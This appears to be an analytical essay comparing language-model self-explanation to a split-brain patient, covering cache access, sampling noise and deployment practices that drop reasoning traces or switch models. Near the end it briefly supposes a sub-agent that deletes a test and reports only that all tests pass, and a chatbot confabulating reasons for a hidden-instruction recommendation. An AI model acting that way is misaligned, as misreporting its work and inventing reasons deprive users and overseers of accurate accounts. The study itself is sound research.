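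The other result comes from measuring what trained models use. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, asked models with 6 to 7 billion parameters for the capital of Italy. Partway through the network, they replaced the states at "Italy" with states computed for "France". The models answered "Paris" when the swap was in the lower or middle layers, but still answered "Rome" when it was in the top third, so by then later positions had already received the information needed for the answer. The models also answered questions about capitals as well as before when random vectors replaced the states at all the earlier positions in about the top 30 per cent of layers.

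On other tasks, the models depended much more on the upper layers. For simple sums, random vectors were harmless only in the top tenth of the network. Of the three models tested on finding answers in a passage, two never fully matched their normal scores, however high up the random vectors began. No one asked these models to explain an answer, which might require upper-layer states that naming a capital does not. Still, the experiments show that an open path in the upper layers can carry almost nothing that affects the output, which would be a functional disconnection.

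### Rebuilding the states from the text

The weights and tokens determine everything in the cache, so if the software deletes it and runs the model over the same text again, the model produces the same keys and values. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model wrote 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and the two versions were identical for all six. Rounding may differ slightly between runs, so a rebuilt cache may not match to the last digit, but its states will be the same for practical purposes.

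P.S.'s left hemisphere could not do this, because it had never received the snow scene. Someone would have had to show P.S. the picture again, on the other side of the visual field. A language model's context normally still contains the text that prompted the answer, unless the deployment has removed it, and the same weights can process that text again from the beginning.

In a post about their experiments, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues reject the common idea that a language model keeps no state between tokens. They describe the cache as a hidden state that persists through a conversation, and add that recomputing it makes no difference to the model. Both claims are right, but this "hidden" state is not private to the model. Anyone with the weights and the text can reconstruct and inspect the cache, which nobody can do for what happened in P.S.'s right hemisphere in the 1970s.

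It also follows that the 163,840 numbers give someone who has the weights no information beyond the text up to that point. The question about Dallas implies Texas, but a model needs several layers to get from one to the other, and the cache stores the result of that computation. A later position that cannot read this result may still reach it by processing the question again. But if the earlier computation followed an unusual path, perhaps because of a misleading phrase in the prompt, a new computation from a different position may not follow the same path.

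Concept injection is the exception, because the vector an experimenter adds is in neither the text nor the weights. If the software deletes the cache and rebuilds it without the injection, the added concept is lost. Injection is therefore useful for testing whether a model reads its stored states, since the concept can't be identified from the text.

### Shared weights are not shared states

The same weights produce an answer and its later explanation, but sharing weights does not by itself give the model access to its reasons, because the weights stay the same throughout and contain no trace of any particular conversation. A popular chatbot runs one set of weights in thousands of conversations at the same time, and the states in one are not available in another. If someone copies the word "Austin" into a new conversation and asks why the model chose it, the model has the same weights as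 before but none of the states from the original conversation, so its explanation can only be a guess based on the word, as an onlooker's would be.

When a model explains an earlier answer, it can access the states it computed for that answer through the cache, which the software can also rebuild from the text. Rebuilding the same states requires the original weights, because a different model would compute different states from the same transcript.

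Even when the right layers can reach the cached states, the model may not use them in its explanation. A later position reads a stored value only if its query matches the corresponding key, and training shaped the weights that produce both. If training never rewarded the model for looking up why it gave an answer, there may be no head that forms the right query at the word "because".

### Parts that might count as separate

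The split-brain comparison would be stronger if some part of the network could steer the answer and had no connection to the part that explains it. Mixture-of-experts models look promising because most of their network is idle at any moment. They replace the single feed-forward block in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a few shared experts process every token and a router picks some of the others according to how well they suit the token. In the first several layers of that model, a fixed formula replaces the router's choice and picks experts from the token's identity alone. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer model that uses 8 billion of its backbone's 552 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each token it generates.

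An expert that the router doesn't select computes nothing for that token. Its weights may contain relevant knowledge, but it formed no representation of the cause and did not influence the answer, whereas P.S.'s right hemisphere did both. The experts that contributed to the answer are a better candidate for the disconnected hemisphere, because the router may not select them again while the model writes its explanation, but later tokens can still attend to what they contributed. Their results were added to the residual stream, from which the layers above computed keys and values. A later token would need the same expert only to redo the computation, and the router might then send it to a different one.

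Vision encoders come closer to being separate. Many models that accept pictures first pass them through an encoder, an often separately trained network that turns each picture into a set of vectors. A smaller network, the connector, converts these into vectors that the language model can process like tokens. If the connector is narrow, the encoder may register details that never reach the language model, much as one hemisphere can see a picture that the other does not. But the language model produces both the answer and the later explanation, and it receives only what the connector passes on. A detail lost at the connector therefore cannot have influenced the answer, and the explanation is not incomplete for omitting it.

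It would be different if the encoder could act without going through the language model. For example, a chatbot might have a separate image filter that blocks certain pictures and puts a standard refusal in the chatbot's turn. When the user asks why, the language model's context contains a refusal that looks like its own but no information about what the filter detected. If the model then gives a reason, all four conditions taken from P.S. hold: the filter represented the cause, the filter produced the act, nothing connects the filter's states to the language model, and the language model explains the act anyway. But this gap lies between two programs combined into one product, so it would exist whatever the language model's internal structure.

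### Designs with a narrower route

All this assumes that every layer can read every earlier position. In many models, some layers can't, which saves memory. With sliding-window attention, a layer reads only a fixed number of the most recent positions. Qasim and colleagues report that 29 of the 34 layers in Google's Gemma 3 4B work this way, which leaves five that can read the whole context. Once an answer has moved out of the window, the model can read the answer's states directly only in those five layers when it generates a later explanation.

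Information can travel beyond the window in several hops, with each position passing it to a later one, but every hop uses up a layer. Suppose the window reaches 1,000 tokens back and the highest layer with full attention is layer 30 of 34. A state that enters layer 32 at the answer has three layers left, so it can travel at most 3,000 tokens. If the explanation comes later than that, the state can reach it only through the written text. This is an anatomical disconnection in the strict sense, inside a single transformer. It applies only to states that form late, since anything already present at layer 30 or below can still get through. If the model represented a cause by layer 30, the explanation may have access to an earlier version of the state but not the final one.

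*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a design that restricts the route in several ways. The model consists of an encoder followed by a decoder. The decoder's layers can attend to the whole context through keys and values computed from the encoder's output, but they can reach the decoder's own earlier states only through a sliding window in each layer. Most prompt tokens do not go through the full decoder, so many of these states are never computed for them. Layers also share their long-range keys and values, a selection step limits which of these a given token reads, and the main cache stores each number in 4 bits, enough for 16 different values. The calculation for Llama would greatly overstate what a position in this model can pass on. An investigator would also have to find out whether the state formed in the encoder or the decoder, because after a few thousand tokens that could determine whether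 any path is left.

Recurrent layers restrict access to earlier computation the most, because they keep a single state of fixed size and update it with each token, whereas attention keeps separate keys and values for every position. Fan and colleagues included a fully recurrent network in their test with computer programs. With three variables it was right 82.8 per cent of the time, much better than the transformer, because it could update a value in place without moving it up a layer. With five variables it fell to 32.1 per cent, which they attribute to having to fit all the values into one vector. Some newer models combine recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers, which can still access the answer's positions directly. In the recurrent layers, information computed at the answer is available at the explanation only if every update in between preserves it. Running the model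 over the text again does not recover overwritten details, because it repeats the same updates and ends in the same state.

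## Checking whether random sampling settled the answer

Access to its earlier states helps a model explain an answer only if those states contain the reason for it. They may not, because the software samples each token at random. If two answers were both likely, the random draw may have settled which one appeared, rather than anything inside the network. An investigator should rule this out before asking whether the explanation missed an internal cause.

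### Sampling as added noise

Once softmax has given each token *i* a probability *p*ᵢ at the chosen temperature, the software has to pick one token in such a way that each comes up as often as its probability requires. The Gumbel-max method does this by drawing a separate random number *g*ᵢ for every token in the vocabulary, adding it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and taking the largest total:

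chosen token = the *i* with the largest log *p*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ

The noise has to follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a lopsided bell shape. A computer can generate it by drawing a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log *u*).

Suppose a user asks a model for its favourite colour, and the network gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 and "green" 0.4. The logarithms are −0.51 and −0.92. Adding noise of 0.10 to blue and 0.90 to green gives totals of −0.41 and −0.02, so the model answers "green", which has the higher total. If blue's noise were 0.60 and green's stayed at 0.90, blue's total would be 0.09 and the model would answer "blue". The model answers "green" whenever green's noise exceeds blue's by more than log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, which happens with a probability of exactly 0.4.

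The network finished computing before the software drew the noise, so its states were identical in both cases and nobody can tell from them why "green" was chosen. The software then adds "green" to the context, where it affects everything the model writes next, but never passes the noise to the network.

### What a true explanation could still report

The model could truthfully answer that blue was slightly more likely and that green came up by chance, or it could describe what made green a likely answer.

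The model has only partial access even to the odds, because the software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores. Scores that give odds of 60 to 40 at a temperature of 1 give 69 to 31 at 0.5 and 98 to 2 at 0.1. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a Gemini model that, after some prompting, correctly estimated its own temperature by judging how adventurous its earlier text was. An onlooker could have done the same.

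When a model reasons before answering, random sampling may have settled the answer even if that answer is nearly certain at the last step. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) describes a reply whose final answer had a probability of only about 40 per cent at the first token but nearly 100 per cent by the last. The reasoning had already fixed the answer by the last token, so any chance event that mattered came earlier.

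There is some evidence that a model's states contain these longer-range odds. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.2 3B finish its reasoning on ten maths questions many times from each token, to measure how often each final answer came up. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these odds from the model's internal states. The probes' error was 0.11, compared with 0.19 for probes that used another model's states on the same text and 1.53 for treating every answer as equally likely. The difference between 0.11 and 0.19 suggests that the states contain information about the odds that the text does not, although the other model was smaller and may have processed the text less well.

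A probe's success doesn't show that the model can state the odds. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a prompt that asks the model to read an ethical dilemma and, without solving it, predict the probabilities it will assign to two actions after reasoning.

### Replaying the same noise

A model always produces the same text when the weights, the prompt and the sampling noise are fixed. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses this to separate the model's contribution from chance. If an investigator keeps the noise fixed and changes one other thing, any difference in the text must come from that change.

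Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, did this by storing the state of the random number generator at every token. They asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct for a story, and it wrote about a Captain Lyra who searches for a golden island. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new random numbers, the new story diverged from the old one within a few words. With the original random numbers, the next sentence was identical, and the plots diverged only later. The new name still changed the probabilities enough to change the ending, in which Maeve gets her lost love back, whereas Lyra loses everything.

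The same procedure can test an explanation. Suppose the user mentioned a garden, and the model gives that as its reason for answering "green". Deleting the remark changes the probabilities to 0.8 for blue and 0.2 for green, so green now needs a lead in noise of log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. In the first draw its lead was only 0.80, so without the remark the answer would have been "blue". The model's explanation was right about that draw, even though chance also had to favour green. With a lead of 1.5, the answer would have been "green" with or without the remark.

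If nobody stored the noise, an algorithm by Ravfogel and colleagues can infer values that fit the text. It draws a total (log probability plus noise) for the token that won, draws a lower total for every other token, and subtracts the log probabilities to get the noise. Many sets of values fit, so the result is a probability. Half of the noise draws that make green beat blue when green's probability is 0.4 would also make it win at 0.2. An investigator who knew only the answer would therefore put the probability that the garden made the difference at one half.

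They used the algorithm to check a technique for editing facts in a model. They edited the older model GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then used the inferred noise to regenerate 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6 per cent of the new sentences put the museum in Rome. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and the founder became a pope. Without the shared noise, such side effects would have been hard to tell from ordinary variation.

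Inferred noise isn't necessarily the noise that occurred. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) infer noise for essays written by school and university students, not sampled from a language model. They then replay that noise with a prompt for a different score, to get a revised essay that still resembles the student's. This is a sensible way to keep two texts similar, but it shows that the algorithm can infer noise for any text, whether or not a model produced it.

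The replay also depends on how the software samples. Suppose it draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks red up to 0.20, blue from there to 0.70, and green above that. A draw of 0.22 gives blue. If a change to the prompt then raises red's probability from 0.20 to 0.24 and blue's from 0.50 to 0.70, the same draw gives red, even though blue gained more. With the Gumbel-max method, the same draw keeps giving the same token unless another token's probability has grown by a larger factor. Both methods produce the same odds, so an investigator can't use the odds to tell which method would give the right answer about a particular draw.

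### How often chance decides

Chance matters little when one token is nearly certain. Entropy measures how far a set of probabilities is from that:

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one token is certain, and 0.67 nats for the choice between blue and green.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy at each token for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The median was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat replies, about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99.7 and 0.3 per cent. It was 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, about the entropy of a choice among nearly six equally likely tokens. So at a typical position in a chat reply, random sampling has almost no effect on which token is chosen.

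A median doesn't show the positions where the draw matters, and a long reply can contain many of them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected more than a million tokens of reasoning on competition maths from Qwen3-8B. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, but a fifth were above 0.672, almost exactly the entropy of the blue and green choice. A 500-token reply with the same proportions would contain about 100 draws with at least that much entropy. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar imbalance across 45.9 million tokens from three other models, where the 60 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

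The uncertain tokens in Wang and colleagues' sample were often words that connect one step of reasoning to the next, such as "however", "suppose", "since" and "because". Chance can therefore affect the explanation as well as the answer. If a model gives different reasons on different runs for the same answer in the same context, the difference may be due to sampling alone.

Most open draws still make no difference to the answer, since the model may only be choosing between two ways of saying the same thing. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) examines one long chain of reasoning in which an entropy-based method picked out ten places where the outcome might change. Six of them came after the answer was settled, when every continuation tested reached the same correct result. Entropy is still a useful first guide, as *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) found that restarting a model where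 its entropy had jumped led to more varied final answers than restarting it elsewhere.

Finding the draws that matter requires trying the alternatives. Bigelow and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. At each token of a reply, they substituted every alternative that had a probability of at least 5 per cent, had the model finish the text 30 times from each, and looked for sudden shifts in the odds over final answers. They tested 30 questions for each of seven tasks. The share of replies with at least one such fork ranged from none, for questions about whether a coin is still heads up, to 63 per cent, for joining the last letters of four names. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that with much more resampling, the odds change smoothly at almost every position, except for these few sharp shifts.

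Some forks were at seemingly minor tokens. In one maths problem, the most likely final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption", and $504 if it continued differently. A model asked to explain its answer of $504 would be unlikely to mention the missing bracket.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, found 709 tokens at which a correct solution became much less likely, in 1,610 maths solutions by seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. Tokens that were not the model's first choice made up 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of all tokens, but 18 to 62 per cent of these damaging ones, depending on the model. When Llama 3.1 8B had gone wrong on a school maths problem, restarting it just before the first damaging token produced a correct answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent when it was restarted just after that token.

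But random sampling doesn't explain all of the damage. In Qwen3-8B, the model was practically certain to write nearly half of the damaging tokens. In both model families that Ko and colleagues could compare by size, unlucky draws accounted for a smaller share of the damage in larger models. If that trend continues, sampling would matter less in today's leading models, but these experiments included no model near that size.

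### Topics settled before the first word

An answer that looks arbitrary may not be due to chance. G. and Lindsey gave Llama 3.1 70B eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each. For all eight requests, the version trained as a chat assistant chose the same topic far more consistently than the version trained only to continue text.

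The network computes the same states for the same prompt every time, so any variation among the 50 replies must come from sampling. If 48 of them are about haggis, sampling contributed little to the choice, and the network has an internal preference that an explanation can get right or wrong. If the replies split evenly between haggis and pizza, sampling determined the choice. Rerunning the prompt with the same temperature and other settings is therefore an easy first check on an explanation.

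G. and Lindsey conclude that the assistant commits to a topic before its first word. As further evidence, they report what happened when they prefilled the model's reply with an opening about a different topic, such as "Haggis is". The model's later predictions were more uncertain than when the user had asked about haggis. The version without assistant training showed the reverse. A cache-patching experiment in the same paper suggests that the model stores its intended topic while reading the request.

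This goes against a suggestion by Bigelow and colleagues that language models decide what to say as they go. In their example, a person who says "hole" when they mean "hotel" would probably correct the mistake, while a model might continue with a story about a hole. Each view could be right about a different part of a reply. The model may have settled on haggis in advance, while a later random draw determines which reason it gives for finding haggis interesting.

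### Registering an unlikely word

After sampling, a model's internal state can reflect that the chosen token was unlikely. A token with probability *p* has a surprise of −log *p*, which is 0.51 nats for "blue", 0.92 for "green", and 4.6 for a token with a probability of 1 per cent. G. and Lindsey grouped internal states by the surprise of the latest token and averaged each group. The averages lay along a curve in order from least to most surprising.

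Shifting the model's states towards the surprising end of this representation made its next predictions more spread out, and shifting them towards the expected end made them more concentrated. The model also had a representation of its own entropy, but shifting its states along that one changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats, so the representation of uncertainty apparently has little influence on what the model does next.

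Real tokens had the same kind of effect. Among tokens of varying likelihood appended to a text, those more surprising than expected from the model's entropy raised the entropy of its next prediction. In a chat, entropy also fell after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected, so a typical draw leaves the model more certain about what comes next.

A model that has written "green" may therefore have an internal sign that the word was somewhat unlikely, but that sign does not show how the word got there. If a person had typed "green" into the model's turn, the context would contain the same tokens and the network would compute the same states. A model that reports "that wasn't the word I expected" could be drawing on a real internal state, but it is guessing if it adds that someone must have inserted the word or that it changed its mind.

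### Causes outside the network

Chatzi and colleagues give an example of how easily a model's stated reason can follow from the word that was sampled. After naming blue as its favourite colour, a model adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If "blue" is replaced with "purple", it adds that purple is the colour of lavender. This looks much like P.S. explaining the shovel, but P.S.'s choice had a cause in his right hemisphere. When noise settles a choice between two colours, nothing in the network represents what settled it, so the first of the four conditions for a cut-off explanation fails. The reason about lavender may be a confabulation, but the network contained no better explanation that failed to reach its output.

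The random number generator's output represents nothing about colours, even if one counts the generator as part of the system because it runs in the same product. The same numbers could have selected a digit or a bracket. But if a remark about a garden doubled the probability of "green", the network may well have represented the garden, and an investigator can still ask whether that influence reached the explanation.

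Greedy decoding removes the random draw by always taking the token with the highest score. If "blue" has a probability of 0.6 and the alternative 0.4, the model answers "blue" every time, and the weights and context fully explain why. Small rounding differences could still change the answer, but only when the top scores are nearly tied. Chatzi and colleagues cite evidence that models perform worse with greedy decoding, so an investigator shouldn't assume that a deployed model uses it.

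The software can also limit which tokens are available. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and top-*p* sampling keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a set share. An application may impose a stricter rule, such as accepting only "red" or "green" as an answer. If the network gave "blue" a probability of 0.6, "green" 0.4 and "red" almost nothing, the model will answer "green" practically every time under this rule. If the investigator reran the prompt, the repeated answers would look like a strong internal preference. To see that the rule decided the answer, the investigator needs the network's scores from before the software applied the rule.

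## Checking whether the deployment removed the cause

A model may lose access to the internal state that determined its answer before it explains that answer. It can draw only on what is in its context, which the surrounding software controls. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", so the software has to supply the conversation again for every reply and can leave out the part that contained the cause.

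P.S. met four conditions: something represented the cause, that representation steered the act, no path led from it to speech, and he gave a reason anyway. In a language model, the context when it answers determines whether a representation of the cause existed and steered the answer, but the context when it explains the answer, which may differ, determines whether a path from that representation to the explanation remains.

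### A trace that disappears before the question

Suppose a user uploads a file containing a four-option quiz question and a stray note that gives the answer as B. The model writes a 500-token reasoning trace that first reaches C, then switches to B because of the note. It replies with the single letter "B". If someone reruns the question with the same sampling noise but without the note, the model answers "C", so the note changed the answer. The user then asks, "Why B?"

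Many systems drop the trace at this point. Ignoring formatting markers, if the file and question took up 200 tokens, the trace occupied positions 201 to 700 and "B" was at 701. In the new context, "B" is at position 201, straight after the question, and the user's "Why B?" follows it.

The stored keys and values for the first 200 tokens stay the same, because those tokens came before the trace. Everything stored for the trace is gone, which in a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B is about 82 million numbers (500 tokens × 163,840 numbers per token).

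The software also has to recompute the entries for "B". The attention heads at "B" could originally draw on the question, the trace and "B" itself, but now they can draw only on the question and "B". Apart from the change of position, the first layer's keys and values are the same as before, because they encode only the token. From the second layer up, the model computes them from a vector that contains no contribution from the trace.

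The state at the last token of the trace, from which the model selected "B", is also lost. In the new context, the token before "B" is the marker that opens the model's turn, and the vector at that marker depends only on the question. If the model had answered from that vector, it might have given C a probability of 0.7 and B 0.2. The rebuilt cache can therefore contain a state from which C was more likely, directly followed by the answer "B".

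Only the answer letter passes from the trace to the explanation. A choice among four options carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and anyone who reads the transcript has the same information.

But the note is still in the file, so the model could find it again and correctly say that the file gave B as the answer. It would be inferring this from the file, as an onlooker could, because it has no record of having relied on the note. It could instead argue for B from the subject of the quiz. It also has no record that its own working led to C, and could learn this only by working through the question again. The missing-path condition therefore holds for the decision to trust the note but not for the note itself.

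It would hold for both if the software had also removed the file. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) names Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as products that manage long contexts with methods such as discarding old tool outputs and reasoning traces.

Someone who runs an open model could instead delete only the trace's entries from the cache and keep the original entries for "B". The model could then no longer attend to the trace directly while writing the explanation. But the heads at "B" had attended to the trace when they computed the original entries, so those entries might still contain some information about the note or the rejected C. The visible transcript would be identical in both setups. The rule that software can rebuild the cache from the text would not hold here, because the context would no longer contain the text that shaped those entries.

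Commercial services don't appear to work this way. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide to the Claude models, a model that does not keep old traces processes the conversation as if they had never been there. When the software drops a trace, the cached text changes from that point on.

### Which models keep their traces

A model's turn lasts until it has finished its reply, including any calls to tools such as a search engine. Providers generally keep the trace available until then. For some models, the software deletes the trace when the user sends the next message, even if that message asks why the model replied as it did and the trace would help to answer it.

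The developer documentation of Anthropic and OpenAI, together with DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* and Google's *Thought Signatures*, gives these defaults:

| Models | Traces from earlier turns |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Kept |
| Earlier Claude Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku up to 4.5 | Dropped |
| GPT-5.6 | Kept |
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Dropped |
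| Gemini from 3.5 Flash | Kept if the developer sends them back |
| DeepSeek V4 | Kept for turns with tool calls, otherwise dropped |

OpenAI does not give one default for all its GPT-6 models, but each response includes the setting that was used, so an investigator can check it.

Whatever the default, developers can clear old reasoning traces to save money or lose them by accident. On Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, the model loses its earlier reasoning if a developer rebuilds its message by hand and forgets the reasoning field. An investigator therefore needs the actual request that produced the explanation, not just the model's name.

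The user may also have information about the cause that the model lacks. When reasoning is on, a different model by default summarizes Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning trace for the user. On the next turn, the software drops the trace, and Claude never receives the summary. A user could therefore read in the summary that Claude relied on a note in the file, then see Claude give an unrelated reason. The psychologists who tested P.S. likewise knew a cause that was missing from his explanation.

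### Deleting the reasoning and keeping the actions

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, measured how losing earlier traces affects a model's work. They note that this loss is common when a service forwards a conversation from one provider's model to another's. In their overview, they write that Anthropic removes old traces, but according to Anthropic's guide, this is now true only of its older models.

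Eight open reasoning models worked on tasks from a standard benchmark that required them to call software functions correctly over two to eight user turns. In one condition, the models could read all their earlier reasoning traces. In another, the software removed the traces from every earlier turn but left the function calls and their results. The models could then see what they had done but not the reasoning behind it, much as P.S. could see his left hand pointing at the shovel.

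The effect varied widely between models. Baichuan-M2-32B fell from 51.8 to 0.5 per cent of tasks solved, and GLM-Z1-9B fell from 19.2 to 2.7 per cent. R1-Distill-14B improved from 0.9 to 4.9 per cent, and the other five models changed by at most 3.1 percentage points. Size did not predict the outcome, since all three 32-billion-parameter models started from the same kind of history and only Baichuan's score collapsed.

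A model that loses a trace may work out its contents again, so a steady score does not show that the trace was unimportant. On one task, Qwen3-8B succeeded without its traces but needed 410 calls, compared with 6 when it had them. Li and colleagues leave open whether most of the other models with steady scores rebuilt the reasoning or never needed it.

If a model reconstructs its reasoning before explaining an action, it gives a reason it found after acting. The reason will often be true, because the same record tends to lead the same model to similar conclusions. In the quiz example, though, a second attempt might miss the note or produce a good argument for B that didn't influence the original choice. A model could score well in this study and still explain its actions this way.

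Li and colleagues measured task success and repeated calls, but did not ask the models to explain their actions. A direct test would be to plant a known cause that affects the answer only through the trace, then ask the model to explain its answer with the trace present and with it removed. Baichuan's collapse shows how much a model can depend on the missing text, but not whether it would invent a reason or report that it had none.

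### Shortened and summarised conversations

When a long conversation exceeds the context window, the software cuts the oldest turns or replaces them with a summary. Huang and colleagues tested how much this harms the next reply. They gave four models, including GPT-5.2, either the full history of real chatbot conversations or a reduced one. One reduced version replaced each of the chatbot's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary, another kept only the latest exchange, and a third removed the history entirely.

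Another model judged the replies. Replies based on a summary were often as good as those based on the full history, or better, and the latest exchange alone was often enough. Removing the whole history made replies substantially worse. One reason shortening the history usually did little harm is that 36.4 per cent of users' later messages made sense without any history.

This is reassuring for ordinary requests but not for explanations, because "Why did you do that?" always refers to something earlier, and the cause may be further back than the action.

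Huang and colleagues give an example of how that can happen. A user asked for code to group data with UMAP, and three turns later asked for a different method, t-SNE. With its earlier UMAP reply still in the context, the model carried over the Jaccard metric, which caused a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. A single comparison could be due to chance, but suppose the earlier reply was the cause. If the software cuts the older turns before the user asks why the new code uses Jaccard, the context contains the faulty code but not the reply it came from. The model can then only say why someone might choose that metric. All four conditions then hold, except for anything an onlooker could work out from the remaining text.

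A summary keeps more, but what it keeps depends on what the summarising model received. In this experiment, that model received only the visible reply. Its summary of the quiz answer could therefore record that the answering model chose B, but not that it had followed a note instead of its own working.

A summary can also introduce a false reason. If it includes the false claim that the model chose B because B fitted the data best, a later explanation may repeat that claim. The explanation would then match the record, and the confabulation would be in the summary. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a feature that summarises older turns and keeps the most recent ones word for word, so an investigator should check whether the cause was in the summarised turns or the preserved ones.

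### Another model takes over

When an application switches models partway through a conversation, the new model receives the old model's words as though it had written them, but it does not receive the old model's internal states. If the old model answered "Austin" without writing a trace, the new model cannot access the internal step through Texas. It can work out that Dallas is in Texas, but it would be explaining another model's answer.

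A written trace can bridge this gap if the new model can read it. Anthropic encrypts its traces and allows only certain models to read each other's. On its own platform, switching from Claude Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 keeps the earlier reasoning, but the reverse switch drops it. OpenAI removes traces when a conversation moves to another model family or to a less capable model in the same family. Both companies restrict traces partly to stop others from training rival models on them. Google's *Gemini thinking* tells developers to send the old traces along and let Google's software handle compatibility, but it doesn't specify what the new model can read.

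An application may switch models without the user choosing the switch or knowing about it. For example, Anthropic mentions applications that fall back to a different model after a safety filter causes a refusal.

In one respect, switching models resembles the surgery more closely than dropping the reasoning trace does, because one network acts and another explains the action. The first model represented the cause and acted on it, but no path leads from its internal states to the second model, which gives a reason. Whether the missing-path condition fully holds depends on how much of its reasoning the first model put into text that the second can read.

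Much the same applies when agents share a task. Suppose a coordinating agent asks another to repair a program. The second agent deletes a test because a comment in the code describes it as obsolete, and reports only that all tests now pass. If the user asks why the test is missing, the coordinator cannot read the comment or the second agent's trace, which are in the second agent's context. But the coordinator's own context normally shows that it delegated the work, so it could say that another agent made the change and offer to ask. P.S. had no such sign that the choice came from elsewhere. If the coordinator instead gives a reason as though it had made the decision itself, all four conditions hold for the two agents taken together.

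### Words the model never chose

A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's turn. If a developer types "B" there and the user asks why, the model may defend B, even though no state inside it selected that answer. The model's explanation is a confabulation, but the model was not cut off from a cause elsewhere in the system, because the system never represented the developer's reason for choosing B.

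Claude models from version 4.6 on reject requests that end with a partly written reply for the model to continue. Developers can still insert invented replies earlier in the conversation, because they supply the history.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell when they did not write a reply in their own turn. They wrote about 1,500 harmless either-or questions, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted reasoning, the start of an answer or a complete earlier reply, and afterwards asked the model whether any of the earlier text in its turn had come from someone else.

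They report balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the altered replies that the model disowned and the genuine ones that it accepted. Guessing gives 50 per cent. When the inserted text argued against its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 55 to 68 per cent, depending on where the text was. It never disowned a genuine reply, so its best result of 67.6 per cent means that it caught about 35 per cent of the insertions:

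(35.2 + 100) / 2 = 67.6

With the strongest prompting, it caught 95 per cent of inserted passages of reasoning. Warning models in advance also helped, but led them to disown more of their own text.

These abilities rarely appear unprompted. In another test, the researchers replaced replies in existing conversations and simply asked models to continue. Almost none remarked on the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. A model asked to explain a prefilled answer will therefore probably accept it as its own and give a reason for it.

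A model that disowns a reply may be wrong. When shown records of software repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered "not me", even for most of the successful repairs it had made itself. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim repairs that had worked than those that had failed. One tool had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed how often models claimed the text. These results do not show that a model compares a reply with the states that produced it. Lindsey's experiment with the prefilled word "bread" tests that more directly.

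After the software removes the quiz trace, the context is the same as if a developer had typed "B" into the model's turn, so nothing in it shows whether the model's reasoning was removed or the model never chose the answer. If the model then denied writing "B" because the letter seemed unlikely, it would be wrong. An investigator should check the software's logs, rather than ask the model, to find out who wrote the answer.

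### Withdrawn instructions and steering

A developer can also remove the cause while leaving the model's reply and everything the user wrote in place. Suppose a shop's chatbot has a hidden instruction to recommend a particular brand of kettle. After the chatbot recommends it, the developer deletes the instruction, and the customer asks why the chatbot chose that kettle. The chatbot replies that it boils quietly. The instruction entered the model's states and changed its recommendation, but the new context contains the recommendation without the instruction or any state computed from it.

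This meets the missing-path condition more fully than the quiz, where the note stayed in the file. A trace that mentions the instruction would still provide a path, but some providers now tie traces to the instructions. On Anthropic's newest models, changing a conversation's opening instructions invalidates any later trace, and the request fails unless the developer has opted to drop the affected traces and continue without them. This rule applies to all accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 for four other models.

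OpenAI has a similar rule for GPT-6.2 and later models, but it makes an exception when a developer deletes a whole message and leaves the others unedited. A trace can then remain after the message it refers to is deleted. The customer can't see the trace or the message, so two chatbots with identical visible conversations may differ in whether they can still find out about the instruction.

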